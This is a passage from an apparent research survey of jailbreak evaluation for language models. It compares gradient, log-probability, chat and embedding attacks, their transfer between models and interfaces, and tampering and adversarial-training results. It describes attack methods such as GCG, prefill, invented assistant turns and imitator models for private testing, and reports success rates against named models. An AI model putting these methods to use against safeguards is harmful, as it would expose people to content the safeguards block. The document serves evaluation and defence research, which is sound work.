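The team also sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2. Single attempts had never succeeded under any judge. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated a rate of about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but the more lenient judges greatly overcounted them.

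The study gives stronger evidence that these choices matter than that any one attack is best. Nobody had checked how accurately Qwen3-30B judged these answers, and two of the attacks also used the same model to write or select prompts. The team did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers define success precisely and say whether a percentage counts answers or requests. Testers should record the attacker's access, the number of answers and searches, and the calls to other models. They should give plain requests the same settings and number of attempts as the attack, and plot success against the number of attempts. They should also check the judge against human labels for each type of attack and language, and the final judge should be separate from any judge that guides the attack.

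### Different levels of access on the same models

A few studies have run attacks with different levels of access on the same models and scored them with the same judge. The most useful, by Sabbaghi and colleagues, used 50 HarmBench requests and checked the successes by hand. In their own attack, Adversarial Reasoning, language models write readable prompts and revise them, using the target's log-probabilities to see which come closest to working.

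| Target model | GCG (gradients) | Template and random search (log-probabilities) | PAIR (chat) | TAP (chat) | Adversarial Reasoning (log-probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 48% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 100% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 0% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 6% | 0% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
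| R2D2, trained to resist attacks like GCG | 0% | 12% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Both chat attacks beat GCG on all five models. The gap is largest on R2D2, which was trained against GCG but got almost no protection against the chat attacks from that training.

These results are consistent with the worst-case rule, because an attacker with gradient access can still run TAP. All five attacks end in text that an attacker could send as a user message, so they differ only in the access used to prepare them and share the same true worst case. Some searches found more of the inputs that work.

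Comparing the best attack available at each level of access gives a better estimate of what each level adds. The best chat attack scored 48%, 76%, 32%, 40% and 100% on the five models. With log-probabilities as well, the best scores were 60%, 100%, 44%, 70% and 100%, a gain of 12 to 30 points on the four models where the chat attack hadn't already reached 100%. Adding gradients raised none of these scores in this study, because GCG, the attack that uses them, never beat the best attack that doesn't.

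The gain from log-probabilities may be overstated, because on three of those four models it comes from the team's own attack, which they had tuned and which used up to 240 queries per request plus many more probability calculations. Still, there is some evidence that the log-probabilities themselves helped, since the attack became less successful when the team reversed the ranking of prompts based on them. A test with no ranking would have been more informative, because a reversed ranking misleads the search.

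Park and colleagues ran three attacks on seven models, using 50 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates existing jailbreak prompts, and they class it as white-box.

| Target model | PAIR (chat) | Template and random search (log-probabilities) | AutoDAN (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
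| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

The log-probability attack beat the white-box attack on six of the seven models. It also beat PAIR on six, often by more than 80 points, but that margin is a poor estimate of what access to log-probabilities adds. The log-probability attack starts from a handwritten template that a chat user could also paste in, while PAIR generated its own prompts with GPT-3.5 as the attacker. PAIR scored 0% on Llama-3-8B here and 66% in the study by Sabbaghi and colleagues, so a stronger chat attack would probably have closed much of the gap.

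Even the system prompt can change which attack succeeds more often. When Park and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to adopt a conscientious personality, the log-probability attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%, while AutoDAN's stayed at 16%.

Chu and colleagues covered the most attacks, but their comparison is harder to interpret. PAIR (61%) and TAP (64%) have higher overall averages than GCG (57%), but the chat attacks' averages include three closed models on which GCG could not run. On the five open models, GCG and TAP tie at 57% and PAIR averages 53%. The team gave GCG 500 steps and most other attacks 50, and says this makes their performance comparable. If the team chose the step counts for that reason, the tie isn't informative.

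Chat attacks have a clearer advantage in compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, including those of the target, the attacker model and the judge. To break half of the requests on Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and templates 23 trillion. GCG never scored higher than PAIR on the nine models where the team ran both. But GCG ran for at most ten steps, compared with 250 to 500 in other studies, so its final scores are weak evidence of what gradient-based attacks can achieve. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran also found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimisation.

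### A fair experiment

A fair test would use the same weights, system prompt, decoding settings and requests throughout, with no filters. It would separately vary the access used to prepare an attack and the access used to deliver it, because the comparisons above vary only the access used in preparation. The table gives an example attack for each combination.

| What the attacker sees while preparing | Delivery as a user message | Delivery as raw tokens | Delivery as embeddings |
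|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | PAIR, TAP or best-of-N | Prefills revised after each reply | Random noise |
| Replies and log-probabilities | Template and random search | Prefills chosen using log-probabilities | Search over vectors without gradients |
| Replies, log-probabilities and gradients | GCG | Prefills chosen using gradients | Optimised vectors |

A fourth column could cover control over decoding. Differences along a row would show the effect of delivery access, and differences down a column would show the effect of preparation access. Each cell should include every attack that narrower access allows, with the total budget shared among the attacks. Otherwise an attacker with gradients would look weaker than one without them whenever GCG did badly.

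Researchers disagree about how to measure the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer arithmetic operations, because these put gradient steps and chat queries on one scale. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, prefer calls to the target model, because outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model and providers limit or ban people who send many harmful requests. With open weights, a tester can record both, along with the hours people spend on each attack. The full curve of success against budget matters more than any single point. In *Fair ASR*'s comparison of chat attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than best-of-N after 5 calls each (60.5% versus 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%).

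Testers should hide from the judge which attack produced each answer, and check the judge's error rates separately for each cell. The test also needs more requests than most of these studies used. With 50 requests and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, as large as some of the differences above. With 200 requests, it is about 7 points. Using the same requests in every cell also helps, because it lets testers compare the attacks request by request.

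No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. Ehghaghi et al. plotted success against cost for attacks with and without gradients, but delivered all of them as text. He et al. matched the number of calls but tested only chat attacks. Schwinn et al. compared embedding attacks with text attacks on the same models, but not at equal cost. The prefill study matched the number of attempts, but its baseline was plain requests rather than chat attacks.

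## Do attacks found through one interface work through another?

Researchers use "transfer" both for an attack that works on a different model and for one that works on the same model through a different interface. Pasting a GCG string found on an open model into ChatGPT tests transfer to a different model. If someone optimises embeddings for Llama 2 and then tries a chat service that runs the same model, only the interface changes, and the attack fails because the service accepts only text. Text attacks sometimes work on models they weren't made for, but optimised embeddings rarely do unless the models are closely related.

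### GCG, from full access to plain text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and searches for the string that makes an agreeable opening most likely, which is also the aim of an embedding attack. Unlike an embedding, a token can't move slightly in a useful direction. GCG therefore represents each position in the string as a list of *V* numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that list, replacing token u with token v changes the loss by roughly

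ΔL ≈ g(v) − g(u).

The estimate is crude because swapping a token is a large change, so GCG uses it only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on some of them and keeps the best.

The search needs the model's weights, but it produces text, usually gibberish, that anyone can paste into a chat. Zou, Wang and colleagues searched on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested the strings on hosted models with 388 new requests.

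| Hosted model | Request alone | One string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column uses the most generous measure of attack success, and the attack also got eight chances per prompt on PaLM-2. Even so, a single string worked on more than a quarter of requests for four of the five models, none of which the team could see inside. The team suggests that the GPT models were vulnerable partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

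Success on the hosted models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the open models did not get worse. The later swaps apparently exploited quirks of the open models.

Zou, Wang and colleagues could also search on several models at once by adding up their gradients, provided the models shared a tokenizer, so that entry 500 in the token list meant the same token in every model. Embeddings have no such common list, which matters a great deal for transfer.

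### Transfer between models in 2025 and 2026

Recent success rates for transferred attacks range from almost nothing to 90%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which reports one of the strongest results, uses invented conversations in which the assistant has already cooperated with the user. It searched for attacks against the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, then sent the 40 conversations with the highest harm scores, unchanged, to five hosted models. They worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

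These figures describe only the best attacks. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model the attacks were designed to break. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5, but only 5% to 27.5% of answers scored 5.

Attacks found on well-defended models seem to transfer better. In the same study, 72% of the attacks found on GPT-OSS-120B worked on the 20-billion-parameter version, while 24% of those found on the smaller version worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Only 2% of the attacks found on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on GPT-OSS-120B. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a large public competition. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other target except Claude Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Apart from attacks found on Opus models,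 only those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5.

An attack that fails on a second model may have failed by chance. When the competition's organisers sent successful attacks to the same Claude and GPT models again, the attacks worked only about half the time or somewhat more. A transfer rate of 40%, for example, would be much more impressive compared with a rerun rate of 50% than with an assumed rate of 100%.

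Models from the same developer don't always share weaknesses. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra. With ten attempts, its success rate was 45.0% on Terra but only 7.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. Moving attacks from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 reduced their success rate from 80% to 70% with one memory system and from 85% to 0% with another. The second system seems to need more exact formatting, so the attacks may have failed because of the software around the model.

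A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker who can query the model could adapt the attack to it. It does show that an attack developed on an open model doesn't reliably work on hosted models without changes.

### What makes a text attack carry over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They used GCG to make 10,000 strings for each of four small models. For each model they also computed a "refusal direction", the average internal activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If v is that direction and a(x) is the activation on request x, then adding string s pushes the model away from refusal by

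push = a(x) · v − a(x + s) · v.

Strings with a larger push transferred better, both to other requests and to other models. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one used in the search mattered much less, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in success across requests on the same model. Transfer between models was again lopsided, with strings from Llama 3.2 working better on Qwen than strings from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. These are mostly correlations, but the team also used them to make more successful strings, which is better evidence that the push itself matters.

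Whether an attack transfers also depends on how similar the models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. Among the most similar pairs, an attack's strength on one model was always a fairly good guide to whether it would work on the other. Results for less similar pairs were unpredictable, and the team calls transfer "highly inconsistent" overall.

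Angell and colleagues then made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Attacks developed on the imitator after this training worked better on the original than attacks developed on it before. An attacker could use this method to build a better stand-in for a hosted model without sending any harmful requests for the provider to notice. But the originals in the experiment were open models with at most 27 billion parameters and no filters around them, so it is unknown how much the method would help against a real service.

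Developers can also use training to make attacks less likely to transfer between related models. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that fine-tunes a small set of added weights to disrupt searches like GCG. Attack strings made for the original model then almost never worked on the defended version, and vice versa. The defence may not help against attacks written in ordinary language, just as R2D2's training against GCG did not.

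### Turning embeddings into text

An optimised embedding usually matches no token. Llama-3-8B's lookup table, for example, has only about 128,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and nothing makes the search stop at one of them. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each vector with the nearest token did not produce effective attacks. The nearest token can be far away, and the search did not test how the model responds to it.

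They had more success using the compromised model to write jailbreak prompts. In the final version of their paper, they optimised one set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests. With those vectors in its input, Llama 2 wrote prompts in ordinary language for the other half, and these succeeded on 43.6% of requests. Without the vectors, Llama 2 generally refused to write any, and the success rate was 0%.

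This shows that embedding access can help produce attacks for a chat window. However, the model wrote 200 prompts for each request, so we can infer little from the 43.6% figure about how well any single prompt works. The baseline was 0% because the model refused to help, not because it tried and failed. Someone who edited the refusals out of an open model might get equally good prompts from it, so the vectors may only have made the model willing to help.

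*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) tried to carry the content of the vectors themselves over into text. The method optimises a block of vectors, has the same model put the block into words, and tests the resulting text as an attack. If the text fails, its embeddings become the starting point for another round. On AdvBench, the final text succeeded on 42% of requests for Llama-2-7B, 51% for Llama-2-13B and 79% for a small Phi-3 model. When the models put random vectors into words instead, the text succeeded on between 2% and 5.5% of requests.

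That comparison suggests that the conversion preserves something useful. But the optimised version could go through up to 15 rounds, and if the random version had only one try, repetition alone might explain part of the gap. With a 2% chance of success per try, fifteen independent tries would produce at least one success about 26% of the time. The quality of the answers is also doubtful. Li and colleagues mainly counted answers that contained the right keywords and no refusal. One answer they printed as a success advises a would-be bank robber to be patient. Under the stricter StrongREJECT grading, the 42% fell to 28%, close to GCG's 25.5%.

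Converted text can also work on other models. LARGO's successful prompts worked on a second model between 8% and 31% of the time, and did better than GCG's in eight of nine comparisons. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried attacks from an open-weight model to hosted services. They optimised embeddings on Qwen2.5-14B, with a penalty for straying from the original text, and then converted them to text. In a test on the same model, conversion lowered the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%. The penalty may explain why the loss was small, since vectors that stay near real text should be easier to convert back.

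The converted prompts succeeded, on average, 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks found through embeddings can therefore work as text prompts on hosted models, but it isn't clear how much the embeddings added. The search started from prompts written by a model trained to write jailbreaks, and the published comparison doesn't include success rates for those starting prompts on the hosted models.

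Other methods use access to a model's internals but still produce text prompts. *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms chosen to move the model's internal representation towards that of harmless prompts. An earlier method, *Deciphering the Chaos* (2024), uses a second language model to translate GCG's gibberish into readable prompts, on the theory that other models will respond better to natural language.

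### Rotated representations

Even when a second model accepts embeddings as input, an attacker usually can't reuse vectors made for the first. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with a simplified network. It turns an input x into H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

We can think of the output as the model's tendency to comply. A second network represents the same information along different axes by rotating φ(x). It also rotates the weights to match, so the two rotations cancel and both networks give the same output for every x. A text attack changes x, so it has the same effect on both networks.

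Now suppose the attacker leaves x alone and adds a vector δ to the internal numbers. The first network's output rises by w · δ. The second network's output rises by w · (Qδ), where the matrix Q describes the rotation between the two sets of axes. For a vector of fixed length, the best choice against the first network points in the same direction as w. With that choice, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first is

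R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If R is 1, the attack transfers fully.

If the rotation is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so R² averages 1/H. When H is large, R is very nearly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H. The average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

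E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, this is about 0.012. The attack's effect on the second network is on average about 1.2% of its original size, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction.

The average harm falls as 1/√H, so it halves when H quadruples. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially as H grows, although Gupta and colleagues write that the harm itself does. By their bound, with H = 4,096, the probability that |R| reaches even 0.1 is below three in a billion.

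An attacker with no limit on the size of δ could try to make up for a small R with a longer vector. At R = 0.012, the vector would have to be about 80 times as long. In the simplified network, this would work if the sign happened to be right, because the output is a plain sum. In a real model, such a large change would more likely produce gibberish.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They optimised soft prompts, which are blocks of vectors placed before the request, on eight language models. The models fell into three groups, each with a common embedding width so that the vectors would fit. Soft prompts optimised on one model almost never made the others in its group more harmful. However, the attacks were unstable, and some runs had little effect even on the model they targeted. They also compared their results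 with GCG transfer rates published in 2023 instead of running GCG on the same eight models. The experiment is decent evidence that embedding attacks rarely transfer, but it doesn't measure how their transfer rate differs from that of text attacks.

The exception was a set of 13 closely related models, made up of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. Soft prompts transferred consistently among them, and many worked as well on another model in the set as on the one they were trained on. The average cosine similarity between two of these models' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models.

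Results from a second measure the team used, CKA, fit the rotation account. CKA compares how two models arrange many inputs relative to one another, and rotating either arrangement doesn't change the score. Some independently trained pairs scored as high as 0.99 despite cosines near zero, as one would expect from similar arrangements along different axes. The measure that Angell and colleagues used to predict text transfer also ignores rotation. It seems that two models must arrange inputs similarly for text attacks to transfer, and must also use the same axes for embedding attacks to transfer.

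Gupta and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images, which many models convert to vectors before the language model processes them. Optimised images do transfer poorly in at least one recent test. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image optimised on a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 24% with no attack, and 20% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 30% with no attack.

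### Which routes are open

Attacks transfer most reliably from a text interface to any interface that gives broader access to the same model. Someone with a downloaded copy can reuse a chat jailbreak without searching again, provided they match the chat template, the decoding settings and any hidden system prompt.

An attack usually becomes less effective when it moves to an interface that gives the attacker less control over the conversation. *ContextualJailbreak* is one of the few papers to measure this directly, comparing two kinds of chat access. Its invented conversations include assistant turns, which users of a finished app cannot write. Putting the same content into a single user message lowered average success on four open models from 97.5% to 73.5%, and the share of answers with full marks from 90% to 29%. Prefill attacks have the same problem, because a chat user can only paste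 the agreeable opening into their own message.

To use an embedding attack through a chat window, an attacker must either convert it into text or use it to make a model write text. Both methods work often enough to matter, though neither has clearly beaten simpler text attacks. Refusing embedding input therefore doesn't stop attackers from using embeddings on an open model to prepare a text prompt.

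Attacks developed on open-weight models sometimes work on hosted models, and they probably work more reliably when the two models are closely related. In the GCG experiments, strings made only for the smallest Vicuna model nearly always worked on the larger ones. A company that publishes a model and sells access to a fine-tuned version of it lets attackers test their attacks privately on the published model first. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and for *Snare*'s defended models suggest that a closely related model can still be hard to attack this way if its developer has trained it differently enough.

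## Does a score at one interface predict the score at another?

An attacker needs an attack that works on the target, but an evaluator often doesn't. If models that do badly at one interface also tend to do badly at another, the evaluator can test the first and estimate the second, even if no single attack works at both. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% under an embedding attack, and 5%, 15% and 25% under chat attacks. The embedding scores rank the models in the same order as the chat scores, even though an attacker can't enter the optimised vectors in a chat window.

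### Predictors and bounds

A score at interface A is a good predictor of the score at B if the two rise and fall together across models. It is a conservative bound if, for every model m,

score(A, m) ≥ score(B, m).

A score can be a safe upper bound without being a good predictor, or the reverse. An attack that succeeds every time on every model gives a safe upper bound but can't predict any differences between models. An attack that always scores exactly half as much as the best chat attack would predict that attack's score perfectly but would always understate the danger.

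Some evidence, from text attacks alone, suggests that groups of attacks carry over between models better than individual attacks do. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to 150 models. When two models came from separate training runs on the same data, the attack template that worked best on one was also the best on the other only 27% of the time. But the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model worked, on average, 93% as often on the second. These figures are approximate because the judge missed many refusals. The models also had only one billion parameters.

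### Tampering with 65 models

Most of the evidence on whether scores carry over between interfaces comes from one study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It compares input attacks, which change only the text of the prompt, with tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activations. Its tampering category includes embedding attacks.

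The team used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published model, for 65 in total. They then measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and scored each attack by how much it raised a model's accuracy. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

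The five input attacks were GCG, a second gradient-guided token search called AutoPrompt, a search guided by token probabilities, a version of PAIR, and a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks were:

- changing the embeddings, within a size limit;
- changing the activations in a later layer, also within a limit;
- pruning, which removes the least important weights;
- fine-tuning on harmless text;
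- two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one of which changed all the weights and the other a small added set.

To see how closely the 11 attacks were related, Che and colleagues used principal component analysis. If A(i, j) is the rise in model i's accuracy under attack j, the method looks for a few patterns v that reproduce the whole table:

A(i, j) ≈ average(j) + c(i,1) × v(1,j) + c(i,2) × v(2,j) + c(i,3) × v(3,j).

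Each model can then be described by three numbers, c(i,1) to c(i,3), instead of 11. The three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have explained well under half. The attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, but the first component mainly separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine. A model's scores under those two attacks can differ a lot from what its other scores would suggest.

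The pairwise correlations show the same split. The input attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). The embedding, activation, pruning and harmless fine-tuning attacks also correlated with them, though generally less strongly. The limits on the embedding attack probably matter here, because Schwinn and colleagues scored 100% on every model without limits, and a score that is the same for every model can't correlate with anything.

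Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper bound on the success of input attacks. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute supplied a harder test, a private attack known only to the authors affiliated with the institute. The bound held on 60 of 65 models. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the attack's success. Five failures in 65 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3% to 17% if the models were independent, but most come in groups of eight from the same method, so the real uncertainty is larger.

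### How much tampering results add to prediction

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results help an evaluator who already has results from input attacks. They fitted linear regressions to predict the best input attack's score from the scores of a few other attacks, and checked them on unlearning methods left out of the fit. With four predictors, r was 0.77 when all were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

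The main text labels these figures r, but the appendix reports the comparison as R², the share of variation explained. That share rose from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already R².

The gain is modest on either reading, and part of it may come from how the team chose the predictors. Each figure is for the best set of four, and the second search included every set in the first and many more, so its best result was unlikely to be worse. Tampering results also did not consistently help to predict the average input attack. Che and colleagues argue, however, that their test probably understates the value of tampering. The two strongest input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, have a correlation of 0.88, so each predicts the other well, but a new attack in the real world may not resemble anything the evaluator has tried.

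### How far apart the levels can be

Scores at two interfaces can correlate across models and still differ widely on any one model. The table gives accuracy on the biology test for the original model and for four of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 0.25.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
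| Representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU (scrambles activations on hazardous text) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| TAR (trained to resist fine-tuning) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect under input attacks, the best of which recovered only two points. Tampering recovered 40, nearly all the knowledge the model had apparently lost. The ranking of methods also changed, with representation rerouting doing better than RMU against input attacks and worse against tampering. The TAR model resisted both kinds of attack, but it had also lost most of its ability to hold a conversation.

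The original model scores higher under input attacks (0.75) than under tampering (0.71), the reverse of the usual order. The true worst case under tampering can't be lower than under input attacks, so the tampering attacks must have missed it. The order probably reversed because this model had no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, while a good prompt could still help it use what it knew.

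### From forgotten knowledge to jailbreaks

These results concern knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, and they may not apply to refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine published variants of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on every model except the compliant one. They found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can differ in at most eight independent directions, so the 96% is less impressive than the earlier 89%.

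The bound also failed for Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the security company Haize Labs. Cascade often scored higher than tampering did, although the two scores correlated. The tampering tests used single messages, but an attacker could presumably hold a conversation with a tampered model too.

The results were also weaker when the subject of the test changed. Tampering scores from the first test were mostly poor predictors of results on a separate biology evaluation from the AI Security Institute, so an evaluator can't assume they carry over to another task, even a closely related one.

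Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that jailbreaks that are stronger as prompts also tend to be stronger when combined with fine-tuning. This gives some further reason to expect a link for refusals, though they caution that they had few data points.

### When developers train against one kind of attack

The correlations among input attacks may hold only for models that haven't been trained against those particular attacks. *MIXAT* (2025) tests the effect of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse anyway.

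Some attacks work on requests where others fail, so the team also reports an at-least-one attack success rate, the share of requests on which at least one attack from a list succeeds. It resembles the any-strategy rate in the prefill study but covers different kinds of attack. Adding attacks can raise this rate but never lower it, so rates from studies with different lists are not comparable.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column covers six attacks and the plain request.

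| Training against attacks | GCG | PAIR | Known handwritten jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 7.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% |
| Rewritten requests | 52.5% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Rewritten requests with perturbed embeddings (MixAT) | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings removed most of the model's vulnerability to GCG, but PAIR worked as well as before, and the at-least-one rate fell by only 7.5 points, or three requests out of 40. A tester who used only GCG would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Training on rewritten requests made the model much less vulnerable to PAIR but no less vulnerable to GCG.

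Forty requests is a small sample and PAIR's results are noisy, so the 70.0% could be far off. Three separate PAIR attacks on one embedding-trained model, based on Zephyr-7B, succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. But PAIR succeeded more often than GCG on all five of the models tested with both, including Llama-3-8B and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After embedding training, PAIR succeeded on 65% to 80% of requests and GCG on 5% to 37.5%.

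The main comparison in *MIXAT* includes 11 versions of Llama-3-8B with various defences or none. Across those versions, the correlation between GCG and PAIR scores is only about 0.2, far below the 0.78 or more between any two input attacks in the unlearning experiments. Noise must account for some of the difference, but training against particular attacks probably accounts for a large part of it.

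The MixAT version also answered only 40% of a set of harmless questions designed to look suspicious, compared with 98% for the original model. Some of the robustness behind its lower scores therefore comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

### Why hardening one interface need not harden another

Every text prompt is also an array of embeddings, but training at the embedding interface covers only a small part of the embedding space, which is why it had no effect on a chat attack. Developers add perturbations of limited size to the embeddings of a harmful request, so the model learns to refuse in a small region around the original wording. PAIR replaces the wording altogether, so its prompts lie well outside that region. GCG keeps the original request and adds tokens to it, which may be why the training helped more against GCG. MixAT also perturbs the embeddings of rewritten requests,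 so it covers small regions around many different wordings.

Training on text has the same limitation. R2D2, the model trained against GCG, scored 0% against GCG in *MIXAT*. Its PAIR score was 7.5% on HarmBench requests but 87.5% on 40 harmful requests from another set. Sabbaghi and colleagues had measured a PAIR score of 98% on the same model, also with HarmBench requests. R2D2's protection against rewritten prompts evidently depends on the requests and on how well the tester runs the attack, so a low PAIR score on one test set is weak evidence of a low score on another.

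### Scores that can serve as a bound

The best result from several fine-tuning attacks is the strongest candidate for a conservative bound. The bound is an observed pattern with known exceptions, and it is informative only when the score is low. If a fine-tuned model still does little better than guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge, prompts probably won't extract that knowledge either. If the fine-tuned model scores 0.66, the chat score could be 0.28 or 0.60.

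For models that rely on refusals, the bound will usually be too high to help. For each of their 21 open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues found a tampering attack that scored above 0.74 out of 1 with little loss of ability. The ordinary models of seven to eight billion parameters all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, so the bound barely separates them. An unlimited embedding attack that always succeeds doesn't separate them at all. One fine-tuning attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case on the other seven.

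A model that resists fine-tuning attacks may still be vulnerable to other kinds of tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but attacks on their internal activations were surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice version of the test.

### Scores that can serve as a rough predictor

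Pruning and harmless fine-tuning are the best-supported predictors, because their results still correlated with those of the private attack. They may do so because they disturb a model only mildly, so the result depends on how firmly the developer suppressed the behaviour. Limited attacks on embeddings and activations are the next best supported. All of this evidence comes from variants of one eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the correlations are clearest in the unlearning experiments.

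No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on models released in 2026. Hossain and colleagues come closest in scale, but they ran no prompt attacks. Their results do suggest that models can still score differently after harmless fine-tuning, which produced an average score of 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 on a version with a defence. Malicious tampering produced 0.85 on both. A replication would have to test whether the defended version is also harder to jailbreak through chat.

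### Scores that do neither job

A model's score on one text attack is a poor predictor even of its score on other text attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 text attacks on ten models with the same judge. GPT-OSS-120B had an average success rate of 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, the rates ranged from 0% to 94%. An average over many attacks can still identify the weakest models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time. But GPT-OSS-120B's low average does not indicate how easily prefill breaks it.

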